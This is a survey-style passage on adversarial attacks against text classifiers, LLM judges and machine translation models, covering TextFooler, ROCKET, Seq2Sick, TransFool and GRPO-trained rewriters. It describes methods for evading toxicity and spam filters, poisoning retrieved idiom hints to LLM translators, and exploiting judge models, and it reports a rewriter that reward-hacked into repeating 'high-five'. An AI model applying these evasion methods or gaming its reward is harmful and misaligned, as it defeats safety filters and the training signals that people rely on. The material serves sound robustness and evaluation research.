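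Perplexity is not a reliable measure of how tidy a text is. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that a crude attack using typos and added words produced more fluent text by this measure than other attacks. They suspect this is because language models are trained on a lot of informal text, which is often messy in similar ways.

Many researchers check grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source tool with thousands of handwritten rules. Morris and colleagues found that it detected more errors after the edit than before in 50% of the texts edited by TextFooler and 32% of those edited by Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the 3,115 edited texts.

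LanguageTool also misses many errors that people notice. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports that the checker found errors in 17.7% of edited texts, while people who saw both versions said the attack had added errors to 40.6%.

### What readers thought of the edits

Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers the original and edited texts side by side and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each pair from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers proposed that a valid edit should average at least 4, or "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one failure, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

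People's judgments of whether an edited text keeps its meaning depend on how the question is worded. Earlier studies often asked people how similar two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

The researchers also mixed original film reviews with TextFooler's edited versions and asked people which ones a computer had altered. People were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 57% of the edited reviews and mistook 19% of the originals for edited ones.

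Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a larger study, with 378 participants and nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants labelled each text positive or negative, and were correct for 88.8% of the original texts but only 71.9% of the edited ones. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

For texts edited by BAE and CLARE, which take their substitutes from masked language models, participants gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. For texts edited by TextFooler, they gave it 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for unedited texts.

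This result looks much better for TextFooler than the rating of 3.28, but the two studies asked different questions. When Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about meaning, TextFooler averaged only 2.47 out of 4. Its edits often change what a review says without changing whether the review is positive, so most of its successes against sentiment classifiers seem to be real classifier errors. That is less likely in entailment, where changing a detail can change the right answer.

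### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with the same search method but stricter constraints, and chose its thresholds to match human judgment. They asked people whether swapping a given word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum similarity between word vectors at 0.9. (They give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, although TextFooler's own paper says 0.7.) They also had people rate texts generated at five thresholds for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. Finally, they rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error.

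The stricter constraints improved the texts. Average ratings for meaning rose to 4.06 on long film reviews and 4.18 on short ones. The average for Yelp reviews rose to 3.94, just below the threshold. People who tried to tell edited texts from originals were now right only 58.8% of the time.

The attack also became far less successful. The table shows success rates against BERT, including those from an ablation, in which the researchers removed one constraint at a time. SNLI and MNLI are entailment datasets.

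| Texts | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word-vector minimum | No sentence encoder | No grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

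The word-vector minimum blocks by far the most attacks. Without it, most of the blocked attacks succeed again, even though every text must still reach a sentence similarity of 0.98. Among the three sets of reviews, success without the minimum is highest for the longest texts and lowest for the shortest. This fits the idea that a word swap changes an encoder's output less in a long text. The grammar checker barely changes the success rate, probably because the other two constraints already remove most of the edits it would reject.

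TFAdjusted probably lost some valid successes along with the invalid ones. In one of the ten randomly chosen attempts that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which TFAdjusted rightly blocked. In another, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Most readers would probably accept that edit, but TFAdjusted found no adversarial example for the review. The rate at which valid word swaps can fool BERT is therefore probably between the two attacks' success rates. For sentiment, where TextFooler's edits usually keep the label, it may be well above TFAdjusted's 5% to 14%.

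### People writing attacks under the same rules

If automatic attacks rarely produce good examples under strict rules, the algorithms may be bad at finding them, or few may exist. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) investigated this by having people write the attacks.

In one study, 43 crowd workers edited long film reviews to try to make RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, misclassify them. The workers could only replace single words and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. Their screen highlighted the most influential words and showed the classifier's confidence after each change.

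The crowd workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 reviews. They had succeeded 86% of the time in a practice round without the rules on meaning and grammar. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowd workers.

Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the edited reviews. Only 58% of the workers' successful edits kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's, 86% of the genetic attack's and 82% each for BAE and SememePSO. Counting only these, the workers produced a valid adversarial example for about 28% of the reviews. Among successful edits that kept the sentiment, the workers' texts were not significantly more or less natural than any of the four algorithms' texts.

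People needed far fewer queries than the automated attacks. Their valid successes took an average of 10.9, not counting queries used to highlight words, while TextFooler's took 515 and SememePSO's about 141,000.

These results suggest that the task itself is hard. Although people understand the text and can choose any word, they still struggled to change the classifier's answer without changing the sentiment. Mozes and colleagues suggest that editing whole phrases may work better than swapping single words.

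TextFooler's 93% again shows how lenient a test can be when it measures only sentiment. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the meaning of that sentence. Raters still gave the full review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so negative.

### Whether an attacker needs subtle edits

So far, better constraints have meant less noticeable edits and closer meanings. Some researchers argue that this is the wrong goal for security. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of attacker by what they are free to submit:

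- an input that nobody can tell apart from a given original
- a visibly changed version of a given original, as long as the content survives
- any input that doesn't look suspicious
- any input that carries some required content
- any input at all

Spammers are of the fourth kind. Their message has to deliver an advertisement, but they can write it from scratch, so there may be no original for it to resemble. The attack doesn't have to be hard to notice, though that might keep it undetected for longer.

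For security research, Chen and colleagues rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above making small edits and keeping good grammar. In one of their examples, PWWS attacked an obscene message that mentioned a toaster. It changed "toaster" to "wassailer", a synonym for someone who drinks toasts, which made the message almost unintelligible. They suggest that a realistic attacker would instead put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end.

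Their own attack, ROCKET, works in this way. It adds distracting words that are common in harmless texts, then inserts spaces and typos until the label changes. It sees only the classifier's labels. Chen and colleagues tested it against a BERT classifier of offensive tweets and had people score how well successful attacks on toxic text preserved the harmful meaning, from 0 to 2:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Meaning preserved (0 to 2) |
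|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

The crude, visible edits preserved the meaning almost perfectly, while the attacks designed to be subtle often destroyed it. This is strong evidence for their view.

The attacks were much less successful against spam filters. Against two BERT filters with over 99% accuracy, ROCKET succeeded 1.1% and 6.5% of the time, BERT-Attack 2.2% and 1.4%, and TextFooler no more than 0.2%. Even with obvious edits allowed, spam rarely got past these filters. But ROCKET started from an existing spam email and kept most of its words, so the experiment didn't test what a real spammer could achieve by rewriting the whole message.

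Spam also has to work on its readers, but it doesn't have to resemble an earlier text. Chen and colleagues accept that fluent spam and fake news get a better response. Dyrmishi and colleagues go further and argue that unnatural text is not a relevant threat if people read it, because awkward vocabulary in a phishing email will make them suspicious. How much the writing matters depends on the message. An advertisement for cheap pills can still work with a few misspellings, but an email that claims to come from a bank needs good grammar and a normal appearance.

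*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a diagnostic test that alters the questions in standard benchmarks for large language models with typos, split words, extra spaces and paraphrases. The edits don't have to be subtle. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting typos, which anyone would notice. An edit is valid if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it.

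That rule suits a diagnostic test better than a requirement that edits be invisible. A benchmark of everyday typing should contain visible typos, and a grammar constraint would defeat its purpose. A test of whether a model understands standard English needs correct grammar, but it can still use obvious paraphrases. Morris and colleagues are right that edits which change the correct answer inflate success rates. Spam research has this problem too, since a spam email that no longer advertises anything is useless to the spammer. Gilmer, Chen and their colleagues are also right that a limit on how much the text changes often has nothing to do with the attacker's problem.

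### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether an edit is valid. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) used one to filter about 940,000 texts from 25 attacks on detectors of toxic language. Some edits were valid, such as replacing "imbecile" with "knucklehead". Others removed the insult, as when "incompetent idiots" running a city became "capable geeks".

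The researchers removed duplicates, texts with poor grammar and unnatural texts. Finally, they kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic. One was Mistral-7B, a general language model, which was right 76% of the time when given five examples. The other, a small classifier they had trained on human labels, had an F1 score of 0.94.

About 265,000 texts remained. In samples of 200, people judged 94.2% of these toxic, compared with 88.5% of the raw texts. The grammar check did not change this share. The last step was wasteful, since the samples taken before and after it imply that roughly three-quarters of the texts it removed were still toxic.

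Newer models seem to be better judges. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered by typos, deleted common words, merged words and split words, the edits most likely to change the answer. On a subset that experts also checked, GPT-5 agreed with them 94.0% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 89.2% of the time. GPT-5 rejected only five of the 2,400 questions. Some of these edits had split a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted a small word that linked two quantities.

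The agreement figure is less reassuring than it looks, because if GPT-5 was as lenient on the subset as it was overall, nearly all of the 6% disagreement must come from questions that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted. GPT-4o scored paraphrases it had written itself from 1 to 5, and 83% of its scores matched the experts' rounded average. But its ranking of the paraphrases agreed only moderately with the experts' ranking, with a correlation of 0.447. The experts had rated almost all of the paraphrases 4 or 5, so there were few differences to rank.

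The edits in Brittlebench were also random or general rewrites. An attack searches for edits that change the victim model's answer, and edits that change the correct answer are especially likely to do so. Suppose an attack generates 200 edits, half of which change the correct answer, and the judge rejects 95 of those 100 and accepts all the valid edits. If the victim model gives the new correct answer to the remaining five, its answer has changed, so all five count as successes. If it also gets one of the 100 valid edits wrong, five of the six successes are invalid, even though the judge was right about 97.5% of the edits. A better victim model makes fewer real errors, so an even larger share of the successes would be invalid.

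When an attack uses a judge inside its search, the search can also find and exploit the judge's mistakes. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) gives an example where a tiny change to a text raised a language model's score for it from 9.3 to 10. Judges can also fail without anyone targeting them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one judge that labelled chatbot outputs harmful or harmless was right as little as 45% of the time on one model's outputs. Judging harm differs from judging whether a text has kept its meaning, but the result is a reason to be wary of trusting a judge on unfamiliar kinds of text.

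Running the judge after the attack has finished is safer, because the search then can't tailor its edits to the judge's mistakes. Guo, Zhong and colleagues did this when they used GPT-4o to check LBA's edited texts. People should still check a sample of the successful texts, because a judge may be much less accurate on the edits an attack selects than on random ones.

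## Attacks on machine translation

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label. Success is harder to judge in translation because a sentence can have many correct translations. "The film was dull" could become "Der Film war langweilig" or "Der Film war öde" in German, so a changed output isn't necessarily wrong.

The correct translation also depends on details that do not affect a classifier's label. Changing "dull" to "silly" keeps a film review negative, but a good translation should now contain the German word for "silly". Nearly every edit that changes the meaning of the source therefore also changes the correct translation.

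Researchers usually measure translation quality by comparing the output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. BLEU, the best-known score, runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many of the output's word sequences also appear in the reference and penalizes outputs that are too short. Nobody has written a reference for the edited sentence, so most attacks use the reference for the original sentence. If an attacker changes "dull" to "gripping" and the model translates "gripping" perfectly, the BLEU score still falls.

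### From worse translations to chosen words

The simplest goal of an attack is to lower the translation's quality score. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) used HotFlip's gradient rule to find the character edits that would most raise the loss for the reference translation. Replacing one character in every word this way cut a German-to-English model's BLEU score to 4.50, while replacing characters at random cut it to 6.87. When the edits swapped neighbouring letters instead, random edits did slightly more damage than chosen ones (4.74 against 4.94). Because random typos also ruin the output, a low score is little evidence that an attack chose its edits well, so the paper recommends testing attacks on more specific goals.

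Some errors also matter far more than others. In 2017, Facebook's system translated an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" as "attack them" because it confused a word with another that differed by one character. The mistranslation led to a wrongful arrest, whereas a nonsensical one would have done less harm.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore proposed two other goals. One is to remove a chosen word, such as "not", from the translation by raising the loss for that word alone. The other is to replace the chosen word with a new one by lowering the loss for the new word. For example, their attack scrambled the German "Psychotherapeut" into "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the model translated it as "psychopath" instead of "therapist". The attack was not allowed to turn one known word into another, such as "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), because "naked" would then be the right translation.

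To measure how cleanly an attack removes a word, they take the original translation T and make a copy, Tₚ, with only that word replaced by an "unknown" marker. The attacked translation T′ succeeds if

BLEU(T, T′) / BLEU(T, Tₚ) ≥ α

A value of α near 1 requires the rest of the translation to stay almost the same. An unchanged translation would also meet this requirement, so the formula is meaningful only when combined with a check that the word is gone. Gradient-guided edits perform much better than random ones on this goal.

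Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked models that read whole words, with two goals of their own. The first is to change every word of the output. Let zₜ(w) be the model's score for word w at position t of the translation, and let sₜ be the original word there. The attack minimizes

Σₜ max(−ε, zₜ(sₜ) − max zₜ(w) over all w ≠ sₜ)

Each term is positive while the original word has the highest score at its position, and it stops falling once another word leads by the margin ε. The paper describes the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but the formula only requires a different word at each position, so an original word could still appear elsewhere in the output.

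The second goal is to make a keyword k appear anywhere in the translation. For this, the attack minimizes

min over t of max(−ε, max zₜ(w) over all w ≠ k − zₜ(k))

The keyword has to be the highest-scoring word at only one position in the output, and the attack can use whichever position is easiest. With several keywords, the attack adds up their losses and prevents each keyword from targeting a position that another already occupies.

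Cheng and colleagues illustrate the danger with an English sentence about a policeman who helps protesters. If "verhaftet" (arrests) replaces "hilft" (helps) in the German translation, the policeman arrests them. But the attack could produce this translation by changing "helps" to "arrests" in the English sentence, which would make the translation correct. The attack's penalty on edit size discourages large changes but does not rule this one out.

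Seq2Sick must also produce real words. When Cheng and colleagues first optimized the word vectors freely and rounded to the nearest words only at the end, all 100 of their keyword attacks on a summarization model failed. They got much better results by returning to real words after every step and adding a penalty that keeps most words unchanged. The final attack often succeeded by changing fewer than three words. They still concluded that these models are harder to attack than image classifiers, because both the input and the output consist of separate words and the number of possible outputs is enormous. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) later introduced another white-box attack that forces keywords into a translation.

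### What ordinary typos did to older models

Early translation models were so fragile that an attacker hardly needed gradients. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three models on transcripts of TED talks with two kinds of typo. They made synthetic typos by rule, and they collected natural ones from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. These are the BLEU scores for German to English:

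| Model | Clean text | Two letters swapped in each word | One wrong key in each word | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN (builds words from characters) | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char (reads single characters) | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus (reads subwords) | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

Natural errors seem milder partly because they affected fewer words. Belinkov and Bisk could replace a word only if they had found a real misspelling of it, and they had one for about 40% of the German words. The wrong-key test altered every word, and the swap test altered every word of at least four letters.

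Commercial software had the same weakness. Natural errors cut Google Translate's score from 38.7 to 18.6 on German and from 43.3 to 16.7 on French. Accepting the first suggestion from Google's spellchecker raised these scores only to 25.0 and 21.4. On Czech, the spellchecker lowered the score slightly further, probably because Czech words have many forms and the first suggestion was often wrong.

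Training on typos helped, but mainly with typos of the same kind. A charCNN model trained on wrong-key typos scored 33.28 on them but only 13.88 on natural errors. A charCNN model trained on a mix of scrambled words, wrong-key typos and natural errors scored about 30 on every kind of German test text, but its score on clean text fell by 3.5 points.

Belinkov and Bisk concluded that training on synthetic typos prepares translation models poorly for natural ones. However, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that training on a mix of synthetic typos recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors. The choice of synthetic typos may explain the difference. The 2019 mix included inserted characters, while Belinkov and Bisk's only rearranged or replaced letters. In a small sample of their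 natural German errors, about a third were missing letters.

### Preserve the source, destroy the translation

These BLEU scores don't measure whether the edited source still means the same thing. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring changes in meaning on both sides, since a good attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation.

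Let x be the original sentence, x′ the edited one and y the reference translation. The model translates x as t and x′ as t′. A function s scores the similarity of two texts in the same language from 0 to 1. The framework then uses three numbers:

source similarity = s(x, x′)

d = (s(y, t) − s(y, t′)) / s(y, t), or 0 if the translation did not get worse

S = s(x, x′) + d

Here d is the relative decrease in translation quality. Dividing by the original score makes languages easier to compare, since a model that starts with a high score has more points to lose. An attack succeeds if S is above 1, or equivalently if d is greater than 1 − s(x, x′). This means the translation must lose a larger share of its score than the source loses in similarity.

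Suppose an edited sentence has a similarity of 0.85 to the original, and the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.42. Then d = 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30 and S = 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.15, so the attack succeeds. A second attack would rank higher if only the translations were compared, with d = 0.35, but it fails because its source similarity is only 0.60, which gives S = 0.95.

The threshold of S = 1 is a convention, and it is only as reliable as the similarity function. Changing "now" to "not" might leave a source similarity of 0.85. If the model translates the new sentence correctly and its score against the old reference falls by a fifth (d = 0.2), S is 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05, even though the model made no mistake. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting source similarity and d separately, and using S only when a single number is necessary.

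### Why chrF replaced BLEU

The framework needs an automatic similarity score, so Michel and colleagues compared three candidates with human judgment. People rated pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning, in well-formed language). The table shows each score's correlation with these ratings, where 1 is perfect.

| Score | What it compares | French sources | English translations |
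|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Exact words and word sequences | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | Words, including stems, synonyms and paraphrases | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | Short sequences of characters | 0.586 | 0.497 |

BLEU treats "asusi", a typo for the French "aussi", as a different word. chrF compares characters, so it gives partial credit for typos and for different forms of the same word, and it needs no dictionary for the language. Its lead over METEOR was statistically significant in French but not in English, where METEOR has better synonym lists. A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 is still modest, and the correlation was 0.383 for French sentences edited only by swapping letters.

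Michel and colleagues then tested a gradient-based attack that changes three words in each sentence. They ran it unconstrained and with each of two simple constraints. The kNN constraint allows a word to be replaced only by one of its ten nearest neighbours in the model's own word vectors. CharSwap allows only swaps of letters inside a word, and only if the result isn't in the model's vocabulary. If no swap works, it repeats the last letter. The unconstrained attack replaced the French word "Pourquoi" (why) with "construisant" (building), while the kNN version replaced it with "interrogez" (interrogate) and CharSwap with "Puorquoi".

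The next table shows average results for French-to-English translation, where S is the sum of the two averages. Transformers are a newer type of neural network than LSTMs.

| Constraint | Source chrF, word-based LSTM | d | S | Source chrF, subword Transformer | d | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 | 0.727 | 0.253 | 0.98 |
| kNN | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 | 0.765 | 0.186 | 0.95 |
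| CharSwap | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 | 0.880 | 0.179 | 1.06 |

The unconstrained attack damaged the translations most, but it damaged the sources about as much. The kNN constraint preserved slightly more of the source but reduced the damage to the translations by more, so S fell. Only CharSwap had an average S above 1 for every model and language pair. Part of its lead may come from chrF, which penalizes swapped letters only lightly. When Michel and colleagues measured the Czech and German sources with METEOR instead, kNN preserved them better than CharSwap.

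The constraints also mattered in adversarial training. A French-to-English model trained only on CharSwap edits translated clean text as well as a normally trained model and lost a third less quality under a CharSwap attack. Training only on unconstrained edits made clean translations worse and didn't help against the attack, probably because many of the edited sentences no longer matched their reference translations.

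### TransFool

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, aimed for edits that read better than typos. Their white-box attack replaces tokens and minimizes a sum of three terms:

attack loss + α × (difference in meaning) + β × (lack of fluency)

The first term, the attack loss, is the average log-probability of the reference translation, so lowering it makes the correct translation less likely. The second is based on the cosine similarity between the vectors of each original token and its replacement. The third uses a language model to estimate how unlikely the new sentence is. At each step, the attack moves the token vectors along the gradient, then replaces each vector with that of the nearest real token.

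Earlier attacks, including Seq2Sick, found the nearest token using the translation model's own vectors, which don't capture similarity well. TransFool takes its vectors from a language model, where words with similar meanings lie closer together. In automatic and human evaluations, it beat earlier attacks on success rate, similarity and fluency. Its adversarial examples also worked against models the attacker had no access to, even ones that translated into a different language.

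Like GBDA's penalties, these terms discourage changes in meaning without forbidding them. The meaning term is averaged over the sentence, so replacing one of 20 tokens with a completely unrelated one adds only 0.05 to it. TransFool also relies on the old reference. Sadrizadeh and colleagues correctly point out that changing a patient's name in a medical text shouldn't make the rest of the translation worse. But a correct translation contains the new name and the old reference doesn't, so a small drop in the score isn't evidence of an error, though a large one may be.

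### Testing without a new reference

One way to avoid relying on the old reference is a round-trip test. The tester translates the edited English sentence into German, translates the result back into English, and compares it with the edited sentence. If the two English sentences differ a lot, something went wrong in translation. Because the comparison is with the edited sentence, nobody has to write a new reference, even if the edit changes the meaning.

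A round-trip test measures two translations at once, so a bad result may come from the return translation. Worse, two errors can cancel out. If a model translates "He kicked the bucket" into German word for word, the German means that he kicked a pail, but a literal translation back gives the original English and a perfect score. Words that the model copies can also come back intact. In Belinkov and Bisk's tests, Nematus copied most of one scrambled German sentence, and a round-trip test might have counted the copied words as correct.

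Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, used other tests that need no reference translation. They used social media posts paired with versions cleaned up by a human editor. The first two tests translate both versions and measure how similar the translations are, using either BLEU or COMET, a neural network that scores translations. These tests measure consistency, so they don't penalize a model for making the same mistake in both translations.

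Their third test uses a quality estimator, QE, which judges a translation from the source alone. With x as the clean post, t as its translation and t′ as the translation of the noisy post, the loss in quality is

ΔQE = QE(x, t) − QE(x, t′)

A mistake that appears in both translations lowers both quality estimation (QE) scores and mostly cancels out in their difference, ΔQE, so this method can catch it only from the QE scores themselves. The estimator's errors also affect the results. For English to German, ΔQE was 6.54 for a small conventional model and 1.15 for GPT-3.5, OpenAI's chat model of the time.

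### Newer models and random typos

Peters and Martins also measured how much newer models had improved at handling typos. They added typos to between 10% and 100% of the words in a test set, fitted a straight line to the loss in quality, and used it to estimate how many COMET points a model would lose if every word had a typo. OPUS is a family of small models that each translate one language pair. NLLB is a much larger model for 202 languages, and Tower is a language model trained for translation. These are the results for English to French:

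| Model | Clean score | Loss from swapped letters | From missing letters | From doubled letters | From wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB, 3.3 billion parameters | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower, 7 billion parameters | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

The four models are almost equally good on clean text, so a normal benchmark would not have shown the difference between them on noisy text. Spelling correction raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points on very noisy text, but it made GPT-3.5 slightly worse.

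Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was about as robust as the larger one, while M2M, another multilingual model of almost the same size, did nearly as badly as OPUS. The gains also varied by language. GPT-3.5 lost 20.9 points from swapped keystrokes when translating from Korean, about as many as NLLB.

Typos that would have ruined a translation in 2017 were therefore a minor problem for GPT-3.5, the best model in this study, and much stronger models have since replaced it. But Peters and Martins tested only random typos. Typos in carefully chosen words do far more damage to classifiers than random ones, and they may also do more damage to these translation models.

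### Wrong hints about idioms

Language models can also look up information before they translate, and an attacker can edit that information instead of the source sentence. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Cracks*, studied systems that retrieve the meaning of an idiom and add it to the prompt. They left the source sentence unchanged but replaced the retrieved meaning with a false one. For example, they changed the meaning given for the Finnish idiom "kankkulan kaivoon" from "down the drain" to "to good use".

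GPT-4o-mini scored each translation from 0 to 3 on how well it conveyed the idiom's real meaning. The averages below cover ten language pairs and three settings: Qwen2.5-7B (a small open model), the newer Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning off, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on.

| Hint in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Its COMET score | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
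| None | 1.2 | 65.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct meaning | 2.3 | 72.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.8 | 66.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A false hint was worse than no hint, especially when the model reasoned before answering. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the hint didn't fit, but used it anyway.

COMET scores did not reflect the problem, and Qwen2.5-7B's score even rose by a point when the hint was false. An idiom is a small part of a sentence, so a fluent translation that reverses its meaning can still look good overall. On three language pairs, COMET's correlation with human ratings of the idioms was between 0.32 and 0.57, while GPT-4o-mini's was between 0.78 and 0.92. An attack that used COMET as its goal function could therefore fail to register some of its most serious successes.

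These results don't fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, since the source sentence never changes. It's also debatable how far the errors are the model's fault. Users who supply a glossary normally want the translator to follow it, and a model that disregards every hint would be less useful. Training Qwen2.5-7B on false hints raised its French-to-English score with an opposite hint from 0.7 to 1.8, but lowered its score with a correct hint from 2.5 to 2.2.

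### Rewriting sentences to make them harder

As translation models improve, standard test sets become too easy to distinguish between them, so researchers have started using attack methods to write harder test sentences. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup et al., 2026) uses gradients to choose token replacements. It attacks Sentinel, a model that predicts how well translation systems will handle a sentence, rather than a particular translation model.

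The stronger of the two methods first makes the text as difficult as possible, which often produces nonsense, and then replaces more tokens until the text is fluent according to a language model. It reduced average translation quality across five languages and three translation models from 0.93 to 0.82 on xCOMET, a metric related to COMET. Asking a language model to replace two words with harder ones reduced it to 0.86. Google's Gemini 3 Flash lost 0.11, nearly as much as the much weaker NLLB, which lost 0.13.

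The method isn't designed to preserve the original sentence's meaning. In one example, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The new sentence isn't an adversarial version of the original in any useful sense, but it can still be a fair test if the translation is compared with the new sentence.

The quality of the English is a bigger concern. Human ratings of grammar fell from 4.0 to 2.4 out of 5, and ratings of whether the text could plausibly appear online fell from 4.4 to 2.8. Ratings of the translations fell much less, from 3.8 to 3.4, and the margins of error overlap. Some of the apparent difficulty probably comes from nonsensical sentences, for which it is hard to say what a good translation would be.

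### Training a model to write the test

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, got more natural results by training a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do the rewriting. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several versions of the same sentence, each version gets a reward, and training makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

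| Term | Weight | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1.0 | Five times the drop in estimated translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2 |
| Similarity | 0.8 | 0.5 if the two texts' vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, otherwise −0.5 |
| Acceptability | 0.5 | A classifier's rating of the English, from −1 to 1 |
| Length | 0.4 | Highest if the length stays about the same, and −2 if it more than halves or doubles |
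| Grammar | 0.2 | 1 − 2 log(1 + e), where e is the number of errors that LanguageTool finds, with a minimum of −2 |

To estimate quality, the researchers translated each version into Italian with two small translation models and scored the results with a form of COMET that needs no reference translation. They trained Llama on the English texts of WMT25, the 2025 edition of a yearly translation competition. Its rewrites lowered the average score on these texts from 0.63 to 0.48. Rewrites by Llama without the extra training scored 0.64, even though its prompt also asked for harder sentences. On texts from the 2024 competition, which the model hadn't trained on, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.54.

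These scores come from the same translation models and metric that were used to compute the reward, so the rewriter may partly have learned to exploit their quirks. The human evaluation is better evidence. Ten native German speakers rated translations into German, a language not used in training. On a scale from 1 to 100, translation quality fell from 56.5 to 41.3, while the naturalness of the English fell from 67.1 to 60.0 and its grammar from 69.8 to 67.1. Translation quality fell about twice as much as naturalness, so clumsy English probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

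Much of the added difficulty comes from slang and idioms. One original text predicted that Guinness would lose its cool that year. After 2,000 training steps, the model wrote that Guinness "gets its mojo whacked". By step 2,500 it was adding "high-five to that", and by step 3,000 it produced only "high-five", repeated, for this text. At step 3,500, the most common word pair in the output was "high high", which appeared 1,965 times. The repeated phrase got very low translation scores, so the difficulty term kept rewarding it despite the other four terms. Zogaj and colleagues monitored naturalness and repetition as well as difficulty, and chose the version from step 2,000, before the collapse.

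The similarity term is too weak to make this a strict attack. Its threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.70, far below the 0.98 that people's ratings supported for English word swaps, although the two figures come from different encoders. The model can also fall below this threshold without losing reward overall, because lowering the estimated translation quality by another 0.16 offsets the penalty of 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.8 points. Zogaj and colleagues had tried a reward that kept rising with similarity, but the model then made only tiny edits and collapsed sooner.

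The rewrites change what the texts say. For example, one original mocked a celebrity for trying to sell poshness to ordinary people, while the rewrite had her "slumming it with the common folk". The rewritten sentence is still a valid test item because the raters compared each translation with the rewritten English. But a bad translation of it can't show that the model fails on a paraphrase of the original, because the human evaluation didn't check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

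## How toolkits build many attacks from shared parts

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published many attacks that nobody could compare directly. Most came with their own code, and some with none. Researchers tested them on different texts and victim models, and Zeng and colleagues add that the programming frameworks and evaluation methods also differed. Anyone who wanted to use an earlier attack as a baseline might have to reimplement it from the paper, and Morris and colleagues note that papers often left out small details needed to reproduce the results.

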